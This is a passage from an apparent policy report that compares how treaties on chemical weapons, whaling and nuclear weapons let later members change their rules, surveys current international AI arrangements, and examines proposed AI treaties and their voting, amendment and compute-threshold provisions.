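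A member first sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then recommends accepting or rejecting it. If no member objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. An approved change normally binds all members 180 days after they receive notice of it.

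Members first changed the list of chemicals in this way in 2019. The year before, attackers in England had used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed, against the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia then made its own proposal, which also covered other chemicals.

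Russia at first objected to the Western proposal but relented once the other members accepted chemicals it had suggested, The Wire (2019) reported, citing the Washington Post. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*.

Russia had no veto, since two thirds of the members could have outvoted it, and this may have made a compromise easier to reach. The founding bargain was never at risk, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The members were deciding only which chemicals needed the strictest declarations and inspections.

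The case is weaker evidence about latecomers because founders made both proposals. A country that joined in 2015 has the same right as the United States to propose a chemical, to object or to vote, but no latecomer has yet used the procedure to add a chemical.

### Whaling: when newcomers change the purpose

Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Its purpose, according to the preamble, was to conserve whales properly and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The founders fixed the general aims in the main text and put the hunting rules, such as catch limits and seasons, in a schedule. Each member of the International Whaling Commission has one vote, and the commission can change the schedule by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions.

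A member that objects within 90 days does not have to follow the change. A founder can therefore opt out of new rules, but it cannot stop the commission from adopting them for everyone else.

The founders set almost no conditions for joining. A government only has to notify the United States, which keeps the treaty's records. It doesn't have to hunt whales or get anyone's approval. Membership had grown to 39 by the commission's meeting in July 1982. Many of the newcomers had joined in the previous five years, often with encouragement from environmental groups, and most had no whaling industry.

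At that meeting, the commission set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, so 78% of the votes that counted were in favour. If two of the supporters had voted against it, the proposal would have failed.

Most of the founders that voted supported the moratorium, but it needed the later members' votes to pass. Of the fifteen states that signed in 1946, eight voted in favour, including the United States, Britain and Australia. Norway, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Peru voted against, two abstained, and Canada had just left. If only the founders had voted, the moratorium would have had 67% support, short of the three quarters required. The later members voted 17 to 3 in favour. Japan, the best-known opponent, was also a latecomer, having joined in 1951.

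The countries that wanted to keep whaling responded to the moratorium in different ways. Norway objected within the time limit and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japanese fishing rights in American waters. Iceland did not object in time. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The commission accepted Iceland's return on these terms by 19 votes to 18, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

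Japan continued to catch whales under an exception for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014, but Japan started a new one there in 2015. In 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow limited commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

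The moratorium was meant to be temporary, and the commission promised to review it by 1990 and consider new catch limits. But lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, and that high threshold now keeps it in place, much as one kept the strict rule in place in the ten-state example. Both sides have therefore kept looking for new members. In 2006 governments that favoured whaling won a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary by 33 votes to 32, far short of the majority they needed to lift it.

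### Was the purpose right to change?

Supporters of the moratorium can argue that the founders' arrangement had already failed. For years the commission had set catch limits far above what whale populations could sustain, partly because whaling governments wanted to protect their fleets. It counted the catch in "blue whale units", with two fin whales or six sei whales equal to one blue whale. Fleets could therefore keep hunting a rare species as long as the total catch stayed within the limit. By the time the commission protected blue whales, few were left.

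Many people had also stopped seeing whales mainly as a source of oil and meat. In 1972 the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, a decade before the commission agreed to a halt. Countries without whaling fleets had a legitimate interest in animals that live largely in international waters. The founders themselves had chosen the voting rule and open admission. In 2014 the International Court of Justice described the convention as an "evolving instrument" because of the powers it gave the commission.

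Opponents reply that the convention requires changes to the schedule to be based on scientific findings and to consider the interests of the whaling industry. The commission's scientific committee had not agreed that every population needed a complete halt to whaling. Some populations, such as minke whales in parts of the Atlantic, could probably have supported a small hunt. To a country that joined to manage whaling, a permanent catch limit of zero looks more like a new treaty than a change to the schedule.

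The moratorium was probably right for most whales in 1982, since members had ignored or manipulated more selective limits for decades. But the founders of another agreement will still want to know whether a large group of newcomers could change their rules in the same way. The founders of the whaling agreement let almost any state join the commission and allowed almost any change to the schedule, relying on a high voting threshold and a right to object to protect them.

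### Nuclear weapons: a date that cannot move

The founders of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made its central distinction, between nuclear-weapon states and all other members, almost impossible to change. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that all members will negotiate towards disarmament.

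Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the date of a state's first nuclear test matters more than the date it joined. France and China did not join until 1992, but they joined as nuclear-weapon states with the same privileges as the other three. India took part in the original negotiations but first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out.

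Under Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A non-nuclear state therefore has a veto while it serves on the board. The same combination of countries must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only those that have ratified it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

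A good argument for keeping the date fixed is that otherwise a country could gain the status of a nuclear-weapon state by testing a bomb, and the treaty would reward what it exists to prevent. The treaty is weaker on disarmament, because the founders set no deadline for their own, although they had set a date that restricted everyone else.

The other members once had more leverage over the nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which a majority would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for stronger review meetings, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They gave up the chance to press the nuclear-weapon states again over an extension, and the promises they received were much harder to enforce.

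Since then they have relied mainly on the conferences that review the treaty every five years. These seek a final document by consensus and cannot change the treaty's text. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Its president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus.

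Viet said a very important reason for the failure was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue.

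A different voting rule might have produced a document in 2026, but Iran or the United States might not have followed it. The disagreement was also not limited to one sentence. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear technology.

Non-nuclear states have also tried another forum, as African governments did with tax. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but no country that has them has joined it.

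The NPT has still achieved much of what its founders wanted. Only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The founding bargain is still in the treaty, but many non-nuclear states believe the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of it.

### Comparing the five

| | What was fixed | What could move | Who could block a change |
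|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | The aim of ending or cutting the listed chemicals | Dates and amounts, for all parties; new chemicals, only for those that ratify | For dates: just over a third of those voting, or half of either group |
| Antarctica | The founders' permanent votes and the truce over territory | Membership of the deciding group and rules for activities on the continent | Any Consultative Party |
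| Chemical weapons | The ban itself, unless no member votes against a change | The lists of chemicals and other technical annexes | For the lists: just over a third of those voting |
| Whaling | The voting rule and a broad statement of aims | Almost every hunting rule, down to a catch of zero | Just over a quarter of those voting; an objector can exempt itself |
| Nuclear weapons | The five nuclear-weapon states | In practice, only the documents of review conferences | For the text: any nuclear-weapon state or party on the agency's board; for the documents: any party present |

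Five treaties are too few to isolate the effect of a voting rule, especially as they deal with such different problems. But the whaling and ozone treaties are useful to compare, because members of both reduced a permitted quantity to zero. Ending CFC use served the ozone protocol's stated aim of eliminating harmful chemicals, but ending the whale catch closed the industry that the whaling convention was supposed to preserve. Founders who let later members adjust a numerical limit therefore also need to decide how far they may change it.

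The moratorium on commercial whaling would have passed even if it had needed separate majorities of founders and later members. Founders voted 8 to 4 for it, and later members 17 to 3. It would have failed if it had needed separate majorities of countries with and without commercial whaling, because most whaling countries opposed it or abstained. The ozone treaty groups its members roughly by who pays and who needs help, so it protects interests that still divide them. Because founders can change their minds or disagree with one another, a rule that protects them as a group may not protect their original bargain.

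Giving every member a veto protects the founding bargain better than majority voting does, but it also lets unrelated disputes interfere with decisions. Canada's application to join the Antarctic group became entangled in the dispute over the war in Ukraine, and the nuclear review conference failed over a sentence about Iran. Under the ozone protocol's double majority, a single government could block an adjustment only if many others in its group agreed.

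## Who is writing international AI rules now, and on what terms can others join?

By late 2026, four international arrangements on AI were competing for governments' attention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had drafted a treaty. China had founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the United States led Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains. The United Nations had set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The EU's AI Act also affects countries outside the EU, including Norway, but it is EU law, not an agreement that states can join.

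| | Who drafted it | How others join | What they accept | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 46 members, 11 other states and the EU | By invitation, if every party consents | Broad duties on human rights and democracy | The organisation's members approve a change, then every party must accept it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it; official summaries name no other drafters | China welcomes newcomers; official summaries give no procedure | Broad aims, with a promise of no unnecessary limits | Official summaries give no rule |
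| Pax Silica | The United States and its first partners | By signing the declaration | Political commitments on supply chains | The participants, by agreeing a new text |
| UN panel and dialogue | The General Assembly | Every UN member already has a place in the dialogue | No binding rules | The General Assembly, by vote |

### A European treaty, open by invitation

The Council of Europe's committee on AI drafted its convention between 2022 and 2024. The 46 member states and the EU took part, along with eleven non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and all African countries were absent.

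The eleven had no vote in the Committee of Ministers, where 46 governments adopted the text in May 2024, but they had influence because the members wanted their signatures, especially that of the United States. The United States pressed for a treaty that would cover private companies only in countries that chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted companies covered everywhere. The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, is a compromise. Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It states its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time.

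A latecomer gets the same choice. The other duties are also broad. Parties must protect human rights when AI is in use, provide remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates, and assess risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. The convention leaves the details to each country and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It excludes defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet available for use. It would therefore put few limits on a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

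Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states, so a newcomer cannot negotiate an exemption as Sweden did for snus, though few of the rules are strict enough for it to need one.

The founders were much less generous about who may join. Under Article 30, a state that took part in the drafting can sign without an invitation. Argentina could do so years from now and join on the same terms as Britain. Kenya, which had no part in the drafting, needs an invitation under Article 31. The Committee of Ministers can send one only after the convention has taken effect, and only if every existing party consents. Any one party could therefore keep Kenya out, much as any Consultative Party can refuse a newcomer a vote on Antarctica.

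Suppose Kenya did join and wanted to require independent tests of powerful models before their release. Article 28 lets any party propose an amendment. The Conference of the Parties, where all parties sit, would give its opinion, and the Committee of Ministers would then decide whether to approve the proposal. If approved, the amendment would take effect for anyone only 30 days after the last party had accepted it, whereas the default rules in the law of treaties would let the willing states go ahead among themselves.

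Kenya could propose an amendment to the convention or block one, but it could not vote on one in the Committee of Ministers, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The same is true of Japan and the United States, although both helped to write the convention. A member government can vote there even if it has never joined the convention. The important division is therefore between Council of Europe members and non-members, and the convention's founders include both.

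Unlike the ozone treaty, the convention has no simpler procedure for adjusting a figure or a list. It hardly needs one yet, since it contains almost no figures or lists. Its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, which could be much more precise. The Conference of the Parties can discuss them under Article 23, and must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect. The first states to ratify will therefore write those rules, and the eleven outside drafters will take part only if they are among those states.

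A state must ratify the convention as well as sign it to become a party. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. It still had too few ratifications in June 2025, when the European Commission proposed that the EU complete its ratification (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025, and accompanying documents). The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not towards the three Council of Europe members. EU members would continue to apply EU rules among themselves, and Article 27 extends this arrangement to other parties bound by those rules. Norway would be in that position once the AI Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement.

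### Founding members in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

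By November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 "founding members" (Xinhua, 2026), but the July signings add up to 37. The Russian trade site Sostav (2026) already includes China in the original 29, so the extra member is probably another country that signed separately.

China evidently gives the title of founder even to states that signed two weeks after the ceremony, when the text was already final. Some of them may have commented on drafts during the preceding year, but the title is no evidence that they did. The 38 founders may therefore include states that had no part in writing the text.

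The obligations of membership look modest. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, relayed a state television report that the organisation would give priority to helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, and would also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The report added that membership would not affect cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on a country's AI development. "Unnecessary" leaves some room for interpretation, but these terms are far less demanding than an acquis.

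Technical standards could be more demanding. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that brings together communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists harmonising them among the organisation's main functions. In Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, also promised to help align global rules and technical standards through the organisation, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. Even a voluntary standard can be expensive to ignore. If a country's hospitals and ministries buy systems built to one standard, switching to another later could mean replacing much of what they own, so a member would want a say in the standard before buying anything.

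Whether it would have one depends on rules that official summaries leave out. Yicai reports that the agreement covers decision-making procedures, the organisation's structure and membership conditions. But neither that report nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) explains how members vote, how they can amend the agreement or whether existing members must approve a newcomer. Neither mentions whether China, as host and initiator, or the founding members as a group have special rights.

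The summaries promise "sovereign equality" and decisions through consultation, but sovereign equality is compatible with very unequal power. The United Nations Charter also rests on this principle, and it gives five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council. If WAICO decides by consensus, Togo could in principle block a standard that China wants. If it decides by majority, China would need allies, which it could probably find among members that hope to receive its technology.

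States are now ratifying the agreement that sets up the organisation. China's legislature approved it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) published. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China's government, according to Vesti (2026). China therefore seems to keep the treaty's records, as the United States does for the whaling convention. This administrative task gives China no extra vote.

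Access to Chinese technology attracts many members to WAICO, but the founding agreement may not guarantee it. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as an initiative on infrastructure and capacity aimed at the Global South, with no major Western democracy as a member. It also cites public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the leaders of Chinese labs said they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Beijing imposed such restrictions, a member without a guaranteed right to the models would have little basis for demanding access. India had the same concern about access to technology when it joined the ozone treaty.

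### An American coalition built on supply chains

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with it. The coalition covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres, and aims to make its members less dependent on suppliers they do not trust. Several of the first partners make things the United States cannot easily replace. South Korea, for instance, dominates production of the memory chips that AI processors need.

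Others joined quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India followed in February, although it had not been at the December meeting. All three endorsed a text that the United States and its first partners had already agreed. The declaration is a political statement and not a treaty, so joining did not require years of negotiation or approval from several parliaments, but it also gave them no legal rights.

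A coalition of this kind has no amendment procedure. The participants can replace their declaration if they all agree, and any of them can leave, so a latecomer formally gives up almost nothing. But American companies design most of the processors used to train advanced models, and the American government decides who may buy the best ones. A partner that hopes for easier access to them has reason to go along with American priorities, even though nobody can outvote it. Semafor reports that the Trump administration also wants to spread American AI around the world, but more selectively than China does.

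In November 2026 the Financial Times reported another agreement, in which the United States and eight partners committed to identifying and protecting AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The summary in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) does not mention Pax Silica. Although the subject is nearly the same, the agreement may be separate from that coalition and have its own members. If so, a country that signed the Pax Silica declaration could already be a latecomer to the newer agreement.

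China proposed WAICO about five months before the American coalition Pax Silica existed, so the idea probably did not begin as a response to it. Some people in American policy circles still see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, according to Tsinghua University's CISS, a Chinese research centre on international security. Competition with Pax Silica may have helped China recruit members or made it move faster.

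### The United Nations: a place for everyone

The UN arrangements avoid the problem of late entry because every member state can take part from the start. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both follow from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments governments adopted in 2024, and both exclude military uses, as an earlier draft (UN, 2025) makes clear. The Council of Europe's convention, another of the broadest texts on AI, also excludes military AI.

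The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. The Secretary-General proposed them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States strongly opposed, as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also noted. Its job is to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. A government therefore gains no direct influence from having a citizen on the panel, though the panel's choice of subjects could affect what governments later negotiate.

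States meet at the UN dialogue once a year, beginning in Geneva in July 2026, to discuss safety, the gaps in developing countries' capacity and how well national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. At the Security Council the day before the dialogue's launch in September 2025, the United States attacked the idea of global AI governance.

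The General Assembly can change the terms of the panel and the dialogue by vote, and developing countries hold most of the votes. This gives latecomers to AI more formal power than any other arrangement does, but there is little they can use it for. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO. It argues that shared baselines and common testing methods for AI systems among the other countries are more promising. A developer in a poorer country could then prove its product safe once, instead of paying for a new certificate in each market.

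That would be a real gain and would not need American or Chinese consent. It would also give the countries that agreed on the tests something to bring to later negotiations.

In September 2026, the G20 issued principles on AI, and 21 states jointly called for stronger oversight of frontier AI. Both texts add political weight but no obligations, because the G20 cannot make law and a joint call does not bind even the states that sign it. Other governments can support such a call by adding their names or repeating the demand, but the G20 has no regular process for applying to join. African countries mostly depend on the single seat in the G20 that the African Union received in 2023.

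Texts without legal force can still shape the rules latecomers must accept, because later drafters copy them. The OECD issued principles on AI in 2019, and the G20 based its own on them the same year. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an "AI system", and the Council of Europe adopted nearly the same wording in Article 2 of its convention. The EU's AI Act also follows it closely. A country that joins the convention in 2030 will therefore accept a definition that it may never have had a chance to influence and that comes from an organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition matters because it determines which systems the rules cover, though it is sensible enough and common wording helps companies.

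### A choice of blocs?

Many governments can fairly complain that they are being asked to choose between texts they did not help write. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI compared seven international initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none.

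WAICO has since given some of those 118 countries a place. Laos and Togo, for example, were in none of the seven initiatives but are now founding members. The RCC, six of whose members signed, welcomed WAICO as a step towards rules that consider countries still building their digital capacity. Xi warned in Shanghai against AI becoming "a solo performance by a single country". But WAICO is open to the same objection, at least until its voting rules show how much the other members can do, because China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify it.

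The part of the complaint that concerns blocs is less convincing, because no arrangement appears to bar its members from joining others. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 and joined WAICO less than two years later. Brazil accepts the OECD's principles and is also a founding member of WAICO. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended WAICO's signing ceremony in Shanghai, although the organisation runs separately from the UN's own process. Countries can belong to several groups and use an offer from one to improve their terms in another, as African governments have tried to do with tax.

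States would find it much harder to remain members of both if the American coalition began to restrict chips for countries that use Chinese systems, or if Chinese and American standards became incompatible. A state that had helped write neither set of rules would then have to choose one, which would put it in the position of Gruber's reluctant joiners.

### Should the frontier states go first?

Defenders of small negotiations reply that the few states that host frontier developers have to agree before anyone else can usefully join. A limit on training very powerful models would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out, just as the ozone treaty would have failed without the largest users of CFCs. Those two governments are unlikely to accept limits that a majority of other states wrote. Each additional state in the negotiations may also bring its own demands or a veto.

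There is some sign that the United States and China could find common ground. CISS points to an American executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and to Xi's call the next month to keep AI under human control. It concludes that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic matter, while trusting each other less. *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race*, by the consultancy Enodo Economics, is more pessimistic, arguing that neither country will sign anything that freezes the other's advantage and that almost any binding rule would freeze one side's advantage. If that is right, other states could wait a long time for the frontier states to agree on rules.

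The reply is strongest for rules about building the most powerful models and weak for rules about how people use AI. The EU regulated the use of AI in hiring, schools and policing without seeking American or Chinese approval, and any country with a large enough market can do something similar. More states are also necessary than the reply implies. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. An agreement that relied on controlling the chip supply would therefore need the cooperation of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, which could ask for something in return.

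Letting two states go first is also risky because they might write the founding terms to preserve their own lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they drafted the non-proliferation treaty with its cut-off date. Other states could then accept a rule that made sense for safety and find that it also kept them permanently behind.

Such a bargain may begin in unofficial talks. Brookings (2026) describes its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University, in which American and Chinese experts have explored new issues in AI and national security before their governments had fully developed their positions. This is useful, and probably safer than having no contact. But ideas that take shape there can become the obvious starting point for formal talks before a Kenyan or Brazilian official has had any chance to object. Brookings thinks AI governance needs both cooperation between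 the two powers and global cooperation. Both could proceed at the same time, with other governments preparing their positions while the United States and China talk.

Very little of the AI rulebook is binding yet, which gives latecomers a large advantage that Britain and Norway lacked when they faced the fishing rule of 1970. WAICO has not yet produced the standards its members might have to follow. The Council of Europe's convention leaves its details to national law and to instruments that nobody has adopted, and neither Pax Silica nor the UN dialogue can impose obligations. Governments that bring a position and the experts to argue for it can therefore still influence most of the terms that founders will later defend. The emerging economies that joined the Basel Committee in 2009 also arrived while the rules were open, but most of them made little effort to change the rules.

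## How could an AI agreement give later entrants a real voice?

The most detailed published draft of an AI treaty would give later entrants almost no power over its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. When Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still saw no political will to adopt it. But the draft is specific enough to test, because its fifteen articles set out who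 could vote, who could change the limits and what consequences a country would face for leaving.

### What would Kenya get?

If Kenya wanted to join a few years after the agreement took effect, it would need the founders' consent under the default law of treaties, because the draft has no article on accession. They would probably give it, since Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to take part.

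Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, it decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The council can add members, but Scher and colleagues have in mind states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which would probably exclude Kenya. The council may also invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, so at best Kenya would take part without a vote.

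Article IV limits the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal, and training with fewer than 10²² needs no permission. If a laboratory in Nairobi wanted to train a model between those limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing. The laboratory would also have to open its code and data to the technical body. That body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but other parties have no equivalent right.

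Kenya could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site anywhere, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The article does not bar a council member from voting on an inspection of its own data centres, so either founder could apparently block such an inspection.

Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. Kenya could recommend an amendment, which the council would have to consider but could reject without giving reasons. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only two parties. Every three years, all parties may attend a review conference that assesses how the agreement is working but cannot change it.

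Leaving would also be difficult. Under Article XV, a state must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. Article XII lets parties act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. As a last resort, they may use military force against that state's AI hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so.

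Kenya would therefore be in a weaker position than Norway is in the EEA. Norway can at least refuse a new EU law, whereas Kenya could neither vote on an amendment nor refuse one without leaving the agreement.

Article VIII gives later entrants more of a say. Every party would send a representative to the division that interprets the bans on AI research and can change what those bans cover, subject to the council's veto. These representatives would help decide what scientists may study.

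### An earlier draft with more votes

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, sets nearly the same limits on AI but distributes power very differently.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: five permanent and ten elected for two years | The United States and China at first |
| Changing a compute threshold | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
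| Amending the main text | Any party can propose; no party may vote against | Only the council can propose and adopt |
| Setting the budget | All parties, with one vote each | The council |
| Paying for it | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council get permanent seats but no vetoes, so eight of the body's fifteen members could lower the limit on training even if the United States and China both voted against it. It is hard to imagine either country signing that. The earlier draft also makes its main text almost impossible to amend, because any one of perhaps 190 parties could block a change.

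The later version solves the first problem by excluding everyone else from the decision. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, and that the agreement will be most flexible if few states have to approve a change. Both arguments have some force, but neither requires denying the other parties a vote. The United States and China could keep a veto over changes without also being able to impose them.

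Other proposals deal more with why states would join, or when limits would apply, than with how later members could revise the rules. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI met common standards. Countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", from 2024, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other members and keep non-members from undercutting them. Both proposals use access to markets or technology as an incentive to join, so they could put latecomers under the kind of pressure that Gruber described.

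Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty that would pause AI development once AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. A country without such an institute might have no part in that finding unless the treaty gave it a role in another country's institute.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when an agreement should relax its limits. None of the eight arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveys sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. This would postpone one of the most important decisions until more states had joined. But the later entrants would benefit from the delay only if they had seats in the organisation. In the example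 Finke uses, the first signatories are assumed to be China and the members of NATO.

### Which rules could stay fixed?

No published draft combines all the devices discussed below, and no AI treaty has tested them. The judgements about how they would work are therefore inferences from other treaties and from the wording of the drafts. The same is true of this division between fixed and movable rules:

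| Rule | Fixed or movable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | Fixed | Founders will not sign if a later majority can replace it |
| The right to inspect | Fixed | Each state accepts inspectors because the others do |
| Voting and withdrawal rules | Fixed | A majority could otherwise vote itself more power |
| Limits on training and on unmonitored chips | Movable, within set bounds | Better methods achieve more with the same computation |
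| The list of dangerous capabilities | Movable | New models can do things that nobody listed |
| Methods of testing and monitoring | Movable, if inspection rights stay the same | Many of the necessary tools do not exist yet |

A clause is "fixed" here if changing it requires a full amendment. That would suit the clauses on purpose and voting rules, but latecomers are likely to question some of the others that founders want to fix. For example, the inspection system in the November draft includes a duty to share code and data with the United States and China. A country with a young AI industry could see this as a duty to hand trade secrets to its two strongest competitors.

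The draft's starting date also affects latecomers. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement took effect, even those above the new limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. A country without one could not legally train its own, a restriction similar to the cut-off date in the non-proliferation treaty. The comparison is imperfect because developers have released many of these models for anyone to download. The founders could guarantee latecomers access to the rest instead of renegotiating the date.

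Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities than the computation that goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training. If prediction improves, an agreement might replace some compute limits with a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. Choosing these capabilities would take political judgement as well as expertise. Finke points out that governments may disagree with an expert council about how to weigh mass unemployment against an AI system that escapes control. Latecomers may well disagree with the founders on this too.

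The methods for checking compliance will have to change because many are still ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard. These tools include meters on the chips and ways to prove how a company trained a model without revealing its data. If the founders wrote the methods of 2026 into the main text, they could be stuck with inspectors in every data centre long after something less intrusive became available.

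Environmental treaties face a similar problem. Bélanger and Morin (2024) note in *Treaty amendment procedures* that many scholars consider adaptability necessary in that field because scientific knowledge advances so quickly. AI poses a further difficulty because the technology being regulated is also changing, and faster than the ozone layer did.

### Why does a compute threshold age so quickly?

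A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. That estimate may understate the pace in 2026, so the table also includes a fall to a sixth each year.

| Years after signing | Operations needed, improving threefold a year | Operations needed, improving sixfold a year |
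|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
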